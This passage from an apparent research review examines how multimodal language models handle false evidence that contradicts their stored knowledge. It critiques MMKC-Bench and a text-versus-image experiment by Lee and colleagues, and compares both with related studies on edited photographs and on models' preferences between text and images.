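The facts about people are birth years, nationalities and occupations, and those about brands are founding years, founders and main products. Jia and colleagues asked a language model to list the most prominent people, buildings and other subjects, then collected pictures from Google and descriptions from Wikipedia. They checked the pictures, the altered texts and the questions by hand.

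They first asked each model the question without any evidence and took its answer as its stored knowledge. They then showed it one piece of false evidence and asked again, sorting the new answers into stored, contradicting and neither, as Su and colleagues had done in *CONFLICTBANK*. They asked every question both as an open-ended question and as multiple choice, where the four options were the stored answer, two contradicting answers and an unrelated one.

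The nine models in the 2025 version were four sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, four sizes of InternVL3, and GPT-4o mini. The main tables give results for one model from each family:

| One piece of false evidence | Kept stored answer | Adopted contradicting answer | Neither | Memorization ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, multiple choice | 67% | 30% | 3% | 69% |
| InternVL3-8B, multiple choice | 49% | 41% | 9% | 54% |
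| GPT-4o mini, multiple choice | 66% | 27% | 7% | 71% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, open-ended | 44% | 40% | 15% | 52% |
| InternVL3-8B, open-ended | 43% | 33% | 24% | 57% |
| GPT-4o mini, open-ended | 56% | 21% | 22% | 73% |

The paper does not report memorization ratios, but they can be calculated from the first two columns. All six are above 50%, whereas those of all twelve text-only models in *CONFLICTBANK* were below 50% when the models were given a single contradicting passage. On these averages, the claimed contrast looks real, although InternVL3-8B in multiple choice and Qwen2.5-VL-7B in open-ended questions are only just above 50%.

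### Facts give a different result from pictures

The averages combine three very different tasks. Here are the results for each, including those for Gemini 2.5 Pro from the 2026 version:

| Kept stored / adopted contradicting answer | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is pictured, multiple choice | 81% / 15% | 48% / 41% | 78% / 11% | 64% / 22% |
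| Facts, multiple choice | 50% / 48% | 46% / 45% | 54% / 43% | 56% / 41% |
| Meanings, multiple choice | 71% / 21% | 70% / 26% | 61% / 30% | 76% / 18% |
| What is pictured, open-ended | 66% / 20% | 60% / 19% | 76% / 2% | 68% / 21% |
| Facts, open-ended | 26% / 62% | 27% / 53% | 36% / 47% | 46% / 35% |
| Meanings, open-ended | 13% / 48% | 27% / 15% | 45% / 5% | 32% / 48% |

The questions about facts are the closest to those in text-only tests. A photograph of Musk does not show when he was born, so the model has to choose between what it learned and what the text states. On open-ended questions of this kind, all three original models adopted the contradicting answer more often than they kept their own. Their memorization ratios were 30%, 34% and 43%, so they would count as highly receptive by the standard Su and colleagues used. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept its own answer more often, with a ratio of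 57%.

*CONFLICTBANK* used multiple choice, so the fairest comparison is with the multiple-choice questions about facts. On those questions, the four multimodal models had ratios of 51% to 58%. These ratios are still above *CONFLICTBANK*'s range, but by much less than the overall averages of 69% and 71%, which are high largely because nearly half the items ask what a picture shows.

Jia and colleagues conclude that the trends are consistent across the two question formats. This holds for the overall averages, but on facts the first three models went from slightly favouring their stored answers to clearly favouring the evidence, perhaps because the stored answer no longer appeared in a list of options.

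(The averages for Gemini 2.5 Pro in the 2026 version are not directly comparable with the others. They give the three kinds of item equal weight, while the other models' averages reflect the number of items of each kind. Weighted in the same way, Gemini's ratio would be about 68% instead of 71% in multiple choice, and 65% instead of 58% in open-ended questions.)

### Dates against occupations

Even the average for facts hides a wide spread. In multiple choice, the models almost always gave up some kinds of fact and almost always kept others:

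| Kept stored answer, multiple choice | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person's birth year | 4% | 4% | 27% | 32% |
| Person's nationality | 26% | 26% | 28% | 29% |
| Person's occupation | 93% | 85% | 96% | 89% |
| Brand's founding year | 3% | 3% | 23% | 13% |
| Brand's founder | 77% | 72% | 67% | 82% |
| Brand's main product | 96% | 86% | 81% | 93% |

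The overall figure for facts depends on how many dates and how many occupations the researchers included. Multimodal models would appear extremely receptive on a benchmark of only dates and extremely unreceptive on one of only occupations.

One possible reason is that some of the false claims are more plausible than others. The instructions for making the false texts give 1975 and 1977 as sample changes to Musk's birth year, and singer and chef as sample changes to his occupation. A birth year that is off by a few years is much easier to believe than the claim that Musk is a chef, and Wu and colleagues found that text-only models accept small errors more readily than large ones.

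Another possibility is that the models had not stored many of the dates. Jia and colleagues did not check whether the answers given without evidence were correct or firm. Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026), in *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, checked this on an enlarged set of the benchmark's celebrities. When Qwen2.5-VL-7B could name the person in the picture, it had also stored the person's occupation in 78% of cases but the birth year in only 34%. Missing knowledge could therefore explain many of the dates the model accepted, but not all, because it also gave up nearly all the birth years it had stored.

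The image may also reveal some of the answers a model has stored. Paraselli and colleagues point out that a model can guess that LeBron James is a basketball player from his jersey. They found similar patterns inside the models when they separately analysed buildings and artworks, where such guesses are harder, so visual clues probably explain only part of the models' resistance to contradicting evidence about occupations.

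The format also makes a large difference here. Qwen2.5-VL-7B kept the stored occupation 93% of the time when given a list of options and 48% of the time without one. For founders, the rates were 77% and 16%. About a quarter of its open-ended answers on occupations matched neither the stored answer nor the evidence.

### When the model can see that the text is wrong

In the items about what a picture shows, the model can rely on the picture as well as its memory. If a picture of the Sydney Opera House comes with text calling it the White House, the picture itself is evidence against the text. Naming the building requires both perception and stored knowledge of what the Opera House looks like. Jia and colleagues count the result as reliance on internal knowledge without separating the two.

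When a text-only model is given one contradicting passage, nothing else in the prompt supports its stored answer. The picture in these items does support that answer, which makes them more like a test with one supporting and one contradicting passage. *CONFLICTBANK* (Su et al.) reports that text-only models also had memorization ratios above 50% on that kind of test, so the multimodal models don't look unusual by comparison.

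The benchmark's results on detecting conflicts fit this explanation. The researchers asked each model directly whether a piece of evidence contained a conflict. The better a model was at spotting false texts about what a picture showed, the less often it adopted them in multiple choice:

| False texts about what is pictured | Said there was a conflict | Adopted the false answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 88% | 11% |
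| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 87% | 15% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72% | 22% |
| InternVL3-8B | 44% | 41% |

Four models are too few to establish a relationship, and a model that knows the buildings well would do better in both columns. But models would also show this pattern if they kept the right name because they could see that the text was wrong. Jia and colleagues (2026) published a sample of Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning in which the model rejects a false identification but accepts a false date.

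A model can follow a picture over text because the picture is clear or because the model generally favors pictures. *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers* (Barua, Mahowald and Rudman, 2026) models the strength of the evidence in each form separately from the weight a model gives to that form. It finds that a model can follow the text when the visual evidence is weak, even if the model gives visual evidence more weight. MMKC-Bench does not vary how clear its pictures are, so it cannot separate these two influences.

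Other tests of conflicting text and images have produced the opposite result. *Words or Vision* (2025) reports that when the text conflicted with the image, multimodal models usually followed the text more than half the time, and that open models did so more than commercial ones. Multimodal models therefore do not generally ignore false text in favour of what is visible.

It is also unclear which picture the false text describes. Jia and colleagues define the false evidence as a text paired with another image of the same subject, and they collected three pictures for each of these items. If the question and the evidence show different photographs, a model could accept that the evidence photograph shows the White House and still name the Opera House in the other. It would then appear to have resisted the evidence when it had only treated the two pictures separately. But Jia and colleagues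 also write that they kept the original image when they altered the text.

### Edited texts against written passages

The false texts in MMKC-Bench resemble the swapped names that Longpre and colleagues used in 2021. The instructions for creating them require changing only the chosen detail. In the example for buildings, a text about the White House becomes one about the Forbidden City, but still places it in the United States and describes its style as neoclassical. The text that renames the Sydney Opera House still calls it an Australian landmark.

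According to Xie and colleagues, leftover clues like these make text-only models keep their stored answers. *CONFLICTBANK* instead has a full passage written in support of each false claim. Jia and colleagues are therefore comparing multimodal models that read short edited texts with text-only models that read passages designed to be coherent. Some of the difference would probably appear even if the same model were tested on both.

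MMKC-Bench also uses the most prominent people, brands and buildings, while *CONFLICTBANK* selected facts by how common their relation type was, regardless of the subject's fame. Yu and colleagues found that text-only models are more likely to stick to a fact when its subject is common in their training data, so choosing famous subjects should make any model look less receptive.

The prompts may also differ. Jia and colleagues' appendix lists the prompts they used to make the data, but not how they told the tested models to use the evidence. Sun and colleagues showed with text that such an instruction can change which source a model follows.

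### What the two cited sources support

In *CONFLICTBANK*, Su and colleagues call text-only models highly receptive only when the contradicting passage is the sole evidence. Jia and colleagues leave out this condition.

WikiContradict is a much weaker source for the claim because Hou and colleagues write that they do not focus on context-memory conflict. Their only remark about a model's reliance on its own knowledge is that GPT-4 is "stubborn", which counts against the claim.

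Jia and colleagues describe both benchmarks accurately elsewhere in the paper, though they call WikiContradict "WikiConflict" in one place. The claim that text-only models are receptive has support, but mostly from a 2023 study by Xie and colleagues, which the paper mentions but does not cite for this claim. That study would have been a better source because it checked the models' stored answers before contradicting them.

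### The same multimodal models with text

Giving the same models the same conflicts with and without pictures would test the contrast directly. Jia and colleagues did not include a text-only version of their questions, so their results cannot show whether a model kept its answer because of the picture or because of how it treats evidence in general.

Results from Lee and colleagues partly fill this gap, because they gave text passages to Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B, two of the models in the tables above. They report how much more often each model followed a passage shown as an image than as text, both in percentage points and relative to the combined rate. Together, these two figures give the rate for text alone:

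| Followed a contradicting text passage | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Passages written by a language model | about 82% | about 94% |
| Real passages with a swapped name | about 68% | about 65% |

Being multimodal does not by itself make a model less receptive to written evidence. Both models are clearly receptive to it, even under this study's strict scoring, and like text-only models, they follow coherent passages more often than edited ones.

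The comparison cannot show why the same models were less receptive in MMKC-Bench, because the questions and passages were different. But there is evidence that pictures play a part. Qwen2.5-VL-7B kept its stored answer about a celebrity's occupation 26% of the time when Paraselli and colleagues named the celebrity in the question, and 61% of the time when they showed a picture instead. The false statement that contradicted the stored answer was text in both cases. The claim that models keep some stored answers more often when the subject is pictured therefore has better support than the broader claim that multimodal models are less receptive.

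### Whether training data explains the difference

Jia and colleagues suggest that the contrast arises because text-only models are trained on long texts that combine several sources of information, while multimodal models are trained mostly on isolated image-caption pairs. In their account, a model trained on such pairs would have little training in combining sources, so it would rely on the knowledge it already has.

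They did not test this. A test would require training otherwise similar models on different kinds of data and comparing how they respond to the same conflicts. Two of their models also followed text passages at high rates, which is hard to reconcile with a general inability to use outside evidence.

The description of the training data as "mostly isolated pairs" does not fit these models well either. According to the *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), the model's training data included captions and documents in which text and images alternate. *InternVL3* (2025) describes training on a mixture of large text collections and image-text data, some of it in the same alternating format. These models may still have seen fewer long, multi-source documents with pictures than without, so the explanation could be partly right.

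Newer models fit the explanation even less. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes joining consecutive pages of books, with their figures and photographs, into sequences of up to 256,000 tokens. If isolated pairs were the cause, training on these longer sequences should make models more receptive, and later tests could check whether it does.

Jia and colleagues offer a related explanation for why models were more receptive to evidence about facts than to evidence about what a picture shows. They suggest that multimodal models train mainly on perception tasks, such as captioning, and less on tasks that require reasoning about facts. Models would then rely on their own recognition for pictures and on the evidence for facts. Qwen2.5-VL's training did include identifying celebrities, landmarks, plants and animals, so it probably recognises the benchmark's famous subjects well. But the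 explanation may be unnecessary, since a picture can contradict a false name more easily than a false birth year, which it usually cannot contradict at all.

Paraselli and colleagues propose a different cause: the order of processing inside the model. A model takes longer to work out who is in a picture than to read a name, and by then it may be too late for the contradicting text to suppress the stored fact. This explanation, unlike the training one, was tested by intervening in the models' internal processing.

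### Two pieces of false evidence

In another test, Jia and colleagues gave each model two pieces of evidence that contradicted both its stored answer and each other. For example, one text might call a building the Eiffel Tower and the other might call it the White House. They call this inter-context conflict, but it differs from the conflict in WikiContradict because neither piece of evidence is correct.

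| Two pieces of false evidence | Kept stored answer | Adopted a contradicting answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, multiple choice | 70% | 28% |
| InternVL3-8B, multiple choice | 46% | 50% |
| GPT-4o mini, multiple choice | 62% | 34% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, open-ended | 38% | 50% |
| InternVL3-8B, open-ended | 30% | 54% |
| GPT-4o mini, open-ended | 58% | 24% |

They conclude that models still rely mainly on their stored knowledge, but in three of these six averages the contradicting answers are more common. The clearest change was in InternVL3-8B's open-ended answers, where the share adopting the evidence rose from 33% to 54%. Part of such a rise may come from the scoring, which now counts two different false answers as contradicting instead of one. On open-ended questions about facts, Gemini 2.5 Pro also went from keeping its own answer more often to adopting a contradicting one more often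 (49% versus 36%).

### Detection and model size

Jia and colleagues conclude that multimodal models can reliably tell when evidence contains a conflict. On whole pieces of evidence, average accuracy was 79% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 75% for InternVL3-8B and 76% for GPT-4o mini, and the 2026 version gives 78% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. "Reliably" overstates these results, because the question required only "yes" or "no", and guessing each answer half the time would score about 50%.

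Some of the results behind the averages were also poor. When shown a single sentence about a fact instead of the whole text, InternVL3-8B had a strong tendency to answer "no". It found only 35% of the conflicts, but correctly reported no conflict in 92% of the consistent sentences. Qwen2.5-VL-7B found only 51% of the conflicts about facts even with the whole text, compared with 87% of those about what was pictured. Failing to notice false dates may be another reason the models adopted so many of them.

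Larger models generally kept their stored answers more often in both the Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3 families. The main tables cover only a 7-billion and an 8-billion-parameter model from these families, so they probably understate how often the larger versions kept their answers. Jia and colleagues suggest that larger models have trained on more data and therefore rely more on their stored knowledge.

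This trend does not distinguish multimodal models from text-only ones, since Longpre and colleagues and Fouilhé and colleagues also found it with text. Su and colleagues, however, found the reverse when the prompt also contained a supporting passage. The trend also does not hold in every multimodal test. When Paraselli and colleagues kept only facts that each model knew, Qwen2.5-VL kept its answer about a pictured celebrity's occupation 61% of the time with 7 billion parameters, 60% with 32 billion and only 22% with 72 billion.

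### What changed in the 2026 version

Besides adding Gemini 2.5 Pro, Jia and colleagues moved the multiple-choice results for different kinds of fact from the appendix into the main text. They now conclude that multimodal models are "easily misled" about dates. This is an important qualification to their general claim that multimodal models are less receptive than text-only ones, but they did not revise that claim. They also kept their explanation based on training, which they still did not test.

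The new version gives the benchmark's size as 1,593 items and 2,701 images, compared with 1,573 items and 3,381 images before. But its table breaking down the contents by type is unchanged and still adds up to the old totals. The researchers may have counted shared images only once, which would explain the lower image count but not the 20 extra items.

In both versions, Jia and colleagues acknowledge that their edited conflicts may differ from natural ones, and call for benchmarks based on real conflicts. Such benchmarks would be more realistic, but they would not settle whether multimodal models are less receptive than text-only models unless the same conflicts were also available as text.

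## The same evidence shown as text and as an image

MMKC-Bench has no text version, so a fair comparison between text and images has to come from another experiment. That experiment should give a model the same passage as text and as an image, changing nothing else, and the passage should contradict a fact the model firmly holds. In September 2026, Lee and colleagues published an experiment of this kind on 13 multimodal models.

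### Changing only the form

The passages came from two datasets originally made for text-only models. ConflictQA has passages written by a language model, and NQ-SWAP has real passages with a swapped name. Lee and colleagues gave each model the passage either as text or as an image of black text on a white background. The prompt contained the passage, the question and a request for an answer of one to five words, but did not tell the model which source to trust.

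A question was kept for a model only if the model gave the same closed-book answer five times. This left 4,049 of the 9,544 ConflictQA questions for GPT-4o, 1,198 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 589 for the larger LLaVA model. Because each model answered a different set of questions, comparing one model's results on text and images is safer than comparing different models.

The main measure is the external-source following rate:

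Following rate = questions on which all three responses give the passage's answer ÷ all questions kept

The image-over-text gap then compares the rates for the two forms:

Gap = (image rate − text rate) ÷ (image rate + text rate) × 100

If a model follows the passage 60% of the time as an image and 40% of the time as text, the gap is (60 − 40) ÷ (60 + 40) × 100, or 20. A positive gap means that the model follows the passage more often as an image. Rates of 6% and 4% also give a gap of 20, so the gap alone does not show how receptive a model is.

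### One contradicting passage

Combining the gaps with the published differences between the two rates gives the approximate rate for each form:

| Followed the passage | ConflictQA: image | ConflictQA: text | ConflictQA: gap | NQ-SWAP: image | NQ-SWAP: text | NQ-SWAP: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53% | 21% | 42.86 | 55% | 34% | 22.63 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41% | 30% | 15.29 | 34% | 32% | 3.80 |
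| GPT-4o | 65% | 54% | 9.75 | 22% | 29% | −14.74 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 87% | 85% | 1.64 | 66% | 51% | 12.98 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 90% | 88% | 1.54 | 72% | 63% | 6.74 |
| MiniCPM-o2.6 | 91% | 89% | 1.09 | 60% | 58% | 1.86 |
| OmniVinci | 87% | 90% | −1.81 | 64% | 68% | −2.87 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 86% | 83% | 2.32 | 71% | 63% | 5.49 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 89% | 82% | 4.09 | 73% | 68% | 3.80 |
| InternVL3-38B | 88% | 88% | 0.46 | 71% | 60% | 8.53 |
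| InternVL3-8B | 92% | 94% | −1.27 | 69% | 65% | 3.44 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-34B | 80% | 89% | −5.34 | 47% | 57% | −9.75 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | 77% | 93% | −9.17 | 28% | 57% | −34.17 |

On each dataset, nine of the 13 models followed the image more often than the text. Presenting evidence as an image therefore does not generally make models more likely to keep their stored answers. Format made little difference for most of the open models on ConflictQA, where the rates of following the image and the text differed by no more than seven points outside the LLaVA family.

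The ten open models also followed most of ConflictQA's written passages (82% to 94%). The three commercial models followed far fewer, and Claude followed only 21%. This is hard to reconcile with Jeripity Venkata's finding that Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed a single contradicting sentence 99.1% of the time.

The strict scoring explains some of the difference. If a model had a 60% chance of following the passage in each response, independently of the others, all three would follow it only about 22% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6). Claude's rate for single responses to text could therefore be anywhere from 21% to about 60%. Even 60% is far below 99.1%, so the questions, the passages or the filtering must also matter. Lee and colleagues do not report how often the remaining answers matched the stored one, so readers cannot calculate a memorization ratio.

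The strict scoring also doesn't show whether Claude's large gap arose because it accepted the passage more often when it was an image, or only because it answered more consistently.

Misreading the images does not explain the LLaVA models' preference for text. When asked to copy out the text in the images, three of the open models, including the smaller LLaVA model, did so almost perfectly. Lee and colleagues did not report this check for the commercial models.

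How a model processes an image before reading it seems to affect whether it favours images or text. Qwen2.5-VL normally leans slightly towards images on NQ-SWAP, with a gap of 9.71 in this experiment. When the researchers cut its images into small square views, as LLaVA does, the gap fell to −37.23, close to LLaVA's own −34.92. Resizing LLaVA's images the way Qwen does moved its gap only to −30.91. The smaller views may have made the text harder for Qwen to read. The researchers report the copying test only for the ordinary images, so their results don't rule this out.

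Other research makes the commercial models' preference for images more surprising. *VISTA-Bench* (2026) reports that 18 models were on average 15.2 percentage points less accurate on knowledge questions when the text was in an image. *Reading, Not Thinking* (2026) attributes such losses to models reasoning step by step much less often when their input is visual. Reasoning less might also make a model miss contradictions with what it knows and so accept more false passages, but this may not explain the preference for images, because Lee and colleagues asked for answers of one to five words, which left little room for written reasoning whether the passage was text or an image.

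*Reading, Not Thinking* also found much smaller losses on real document images, such as pages from papers and Wikipedia, than on artificial ones. Lee and colleagues used only artificial images, so the gaps they measured may not apply to scanned documents or screenshots.

### When the text and the image disagree

Lee and colleagues next gave each model two passages, one as text and one as an image. The passages contradicted each other, and both contradicted a correct stored answer. Each passage appeared in both forms, so a more convincing passage could not favour one form overall. The approximate rates for five models on ConflictQA were:

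| Followed image / followed text | Image first | Text first |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 38% / 4% | 30% / 3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22% / 21% | 34% / 8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 13% / 73% | 74% / 11% |
| InternVL3-8B | 3% / 90% | 70% / 18% |
| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | 2% / 90% | 2% / 90% |

Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B mostly followed whichever passage came last. Changing the order reversed the preference between text and image in eight of the 13 models on ConflictQA and six on NQ-SWAP. The smaller LLaVA model preferred the text in both orders and Claude preferred the image, though Claude followed neither passage consistently on more than half of the questions.

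(The published figures have some errors. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B on NQ-SWAP with the image first, the main results show a preference for the image and the appendix shows one for the text. If the appendix is right, the order reversed seven models' preferences on that dataset. GPT-4o's two figures for ConflictQA with the image first cannot both be right, because together they imply rates above 100%.)

The gaps were usually much smaller on NQ-SWAP. OmniVinci's gaps were −64.66 and 86.58 on ConflictQA but less than one point from zero on NQ-SWAP. Lee and colleagues suggest that the form of the evidence matters more when the passages differ more in content. When they hid the answers, the original and altered passages were identical in 97.9% of NQ-SWAP's pairs and in none of ConflictQA's.

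They also tested pairs in which both passages were text or both were images, and no gap on ConflictQA was larger than about 20. This suggests that order matters most when one passage is text and the other is an image. However, they do not explain how they calculated an image-over-text gap for these pairs.

### Attempts to even out the two forms

Asking models to consider the text and the image jointly did not reliably reduce the gap. It reduced Qwen2.5-VL-7B's gap whether the text or the image came first, but it raised GPT-5.4's gap from 1.80 to 71.26 when the image came first.

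Further training worked somewhat better. Lee and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 2,620 examples, most of them NQ-SWAP questions with a false passage shown as an image and the original answer marked as correct. Longpre and colleagues had done the reverse, training a model to give the swapped answer. The training reduced Qwen's gap from 73.82 to 52.04 when the text came first, but barely changed it when the image came first.

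The training also affected false and true passages differently:

| Qwen2.5-VL-7B followed a single passage shown as an image | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| False passage | 92.89% | 83.26% |
| True passage | 80.36% | 83.93% |

Before training, the model followed false passages more often than true ones, so its receptiveness did not show good judgement. The true passages came up only on questions it had answered wrongly, and those questions may have been harder or less clear. After training, it followed both kinds of passage about equally often, but it still accepted most of the false ones.

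Two other methods mainly shifted the model towards text. One trained it to prefer the right answer over the false one in the image, and the other adjusted its internal state as it answered. Both reduced its preference for the image when the text came first, but strengthened its preference for the text when the image came first.

### Photographs that contradict what a model knows

A photograph can present evidence without words, unlike a picture of a passage. For *KOALA*, also known as SegSub, Carragher, Rao and colleagues (2025) edited photographs from existing question sets. In one test, they changed an object's colour or shape and asked five models about that feature. The models gave the original answer only about 20% of the time.

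From this, Carragher and colleagues conclude that multimodal models rely less on stored knowledge than text-only models do, which is the opposite of the conclusion drawn from MMKC-Bench. Both conclusions are weakened because neither study tested text-only models, so the outcome depends on which pictures and which older text results the researchers chose.

They also did not check what the models would answer without a picture. One question is about the colour of the horse Eli Bremer rode at the 2008 Olympics, which few models are likely to know. Some edits had also failed. Two people checked a sample of the recoloured and reshaped images and judged that the new answer matched the picture in only 76% of cases, so some of the "original" answers may have been right.

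In a second test, the researchers removed the object that the question was about. No model recognised more than 30% of these questions as unanswerable. When they removed the bat from a picture of a batsman in a stadium, ChatGPT still said he was holding one. It did not make this mistake with a child in a field, where less of the scene suggested a bat.

In a third test, models saw two photographs of the same subject, one of them edited. They acknowledged the conflict less than 1% of the time and usually picked one of the two answers, apparently at random. In WikiContradict's test with two passages, models also tended to give one answer without mentioning the other.

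Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *When Seeing Overrides Knowing*, did check what their two models would answer without a picture. The images showed impossible scenes, such as a wolf howling at the sun, and the models completed sentences like "The wolf is howling at the". The researchers kept only the cases where the model preferred the common-sense word ("moon") without the image, which left 436 for LLaVA-NeXT-7B and 432 for Gemma3-12B.

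Two studies found that newer models gave the usual answer more often. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on counting visible parts in pictures edited to change the number, such as a picture of a rabbit with four ears. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (Sun, Tu and colleagues, 2026) used a wider range of edits, including changes to logos, everyday objects and brain scans.

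| Study | Check on the usual answer | Usual answer given despite the picture |
|---|---|---|
| Carragher and colleagues | Same question with the unedited picture | About 20% |
| Ortu and colleagues | Same sentence without the picture | 27% (LLaVA-NeXT), 24% (Gemma3) |
| Alzahrani and colleagues | Same question with the unedited picture | 39.1% (average of 16 models) |
| Sun, Tu and colleagues | Same question with the unedited picture | 51.3% (GPT-5), 51.0% (Claude Sonnet 4) |

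A correct answer about an unedited picture is weak evidence that a model has the fact stored, because the model can read the answer from the picture. But it shows that the model can handle the question. In the counting test, models averaged 91.6% accuracy on unedited pictures and 49.5% on edited ones. People scored 97.5% on the edited pictures, so the changes were easy to see.

Models gave the usual count in 64–67% of cases when the edit removed a part, but in only 22–36% when it added one. The prompt can also matter. Sun, Tu and colleagues reminded models of what is normally true before asking each question, which probably raised their figures. When Alzahrani and colleagues warned models that pictures might be altered, accuracy on edited pictures rose by only 4.3 points.

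These studies also differ from text-only tests in what the evidence contradicts. A passage stating that London is the capital of Poland contradicts a fact, but a picture of a blue strawberry is compatible with strawberries usually being red. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) uses this difference by asking both what colour the strawberry in a recoloured picture is and what colour strawberries usually are. It analyses only the cases in which the model answered both questions correctly. A model that answers "blue" to the first question has described the picture without giving up its general knowledge.

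### Photographs against text

Other studies pair a photograph with a false description of it. Both answers are in the prompt, and the model usually has no stored answer because the photograph is unfamiliar. These studies are therefore closer to tests of inter-context conflict than to tests of receptiveness.

*Words or Vision* calls a preference for text "blind faith in text". It measures this preference by dividing the number of answers that follow the text by the number that follow either the text or the image. In one test, models answered general questions about photographs paired with false descriptions. Even though the prompt warned that the text might be wrong, the ratio was 85.5% for LLaVA-NeXT-7B, 52.4% for GPT-4o mini, 27.1% for GPT-4o and 9.6% for Claude Sonnet.

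The ratio varied with the task as well as the model. GPT-4o followed the text in 49.0% of decided cases on mathematical problems with pictures, but in only 0.8% when identifying a website's brand from a screenshot and altered page code. In Phi3.5, putting the text before the image increased the preference for text. Most open models in the experiment by Lee and colleagues instead favoured text more when it came second, so the effect of order is no more predictable here than with two text passages.

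Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Steering Modality Preferences in Multi-modal LLMs*, controlled more conditions. They selected 2,000 pairs of photographs and contradicting texts that even weak models could understand separately. Every tested model scored above 95% when given only the photograph or only the text. They also asked each question with the answer options in both orders and dropped inconsistent answers. Most of the 20 models followed the text more often than the image, and LLaVA1.5-7B followed the image in only 13.4% of decided cases. The Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3 models followed the image more often, and this tendency was stronger in larger models.

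Lee and colleagues present their results as contradicting the widely reported preference for text, but the studies tested different things. A model can follow a written description over a photograph and still follow a passage slightly more often when the passage is shown as an image instead of as text. The LLaVA models are the most consistent, favouring text in all three studies.

Most studies of this kind use a clear photograph and a clear text, so they measure a model's preference at only one level of quality. Barua and colleagues degraded the text and the image separately, and found that models relied less on whichever was degraded. *Beyond Modality Preference* (2026) reports a similar effect in a Qwen3 model. As the image got worse, the model's accuracy with the image alone fell gradually, but when a contradicting text was also present, its answers switched abruptly from following the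 image to following the text.
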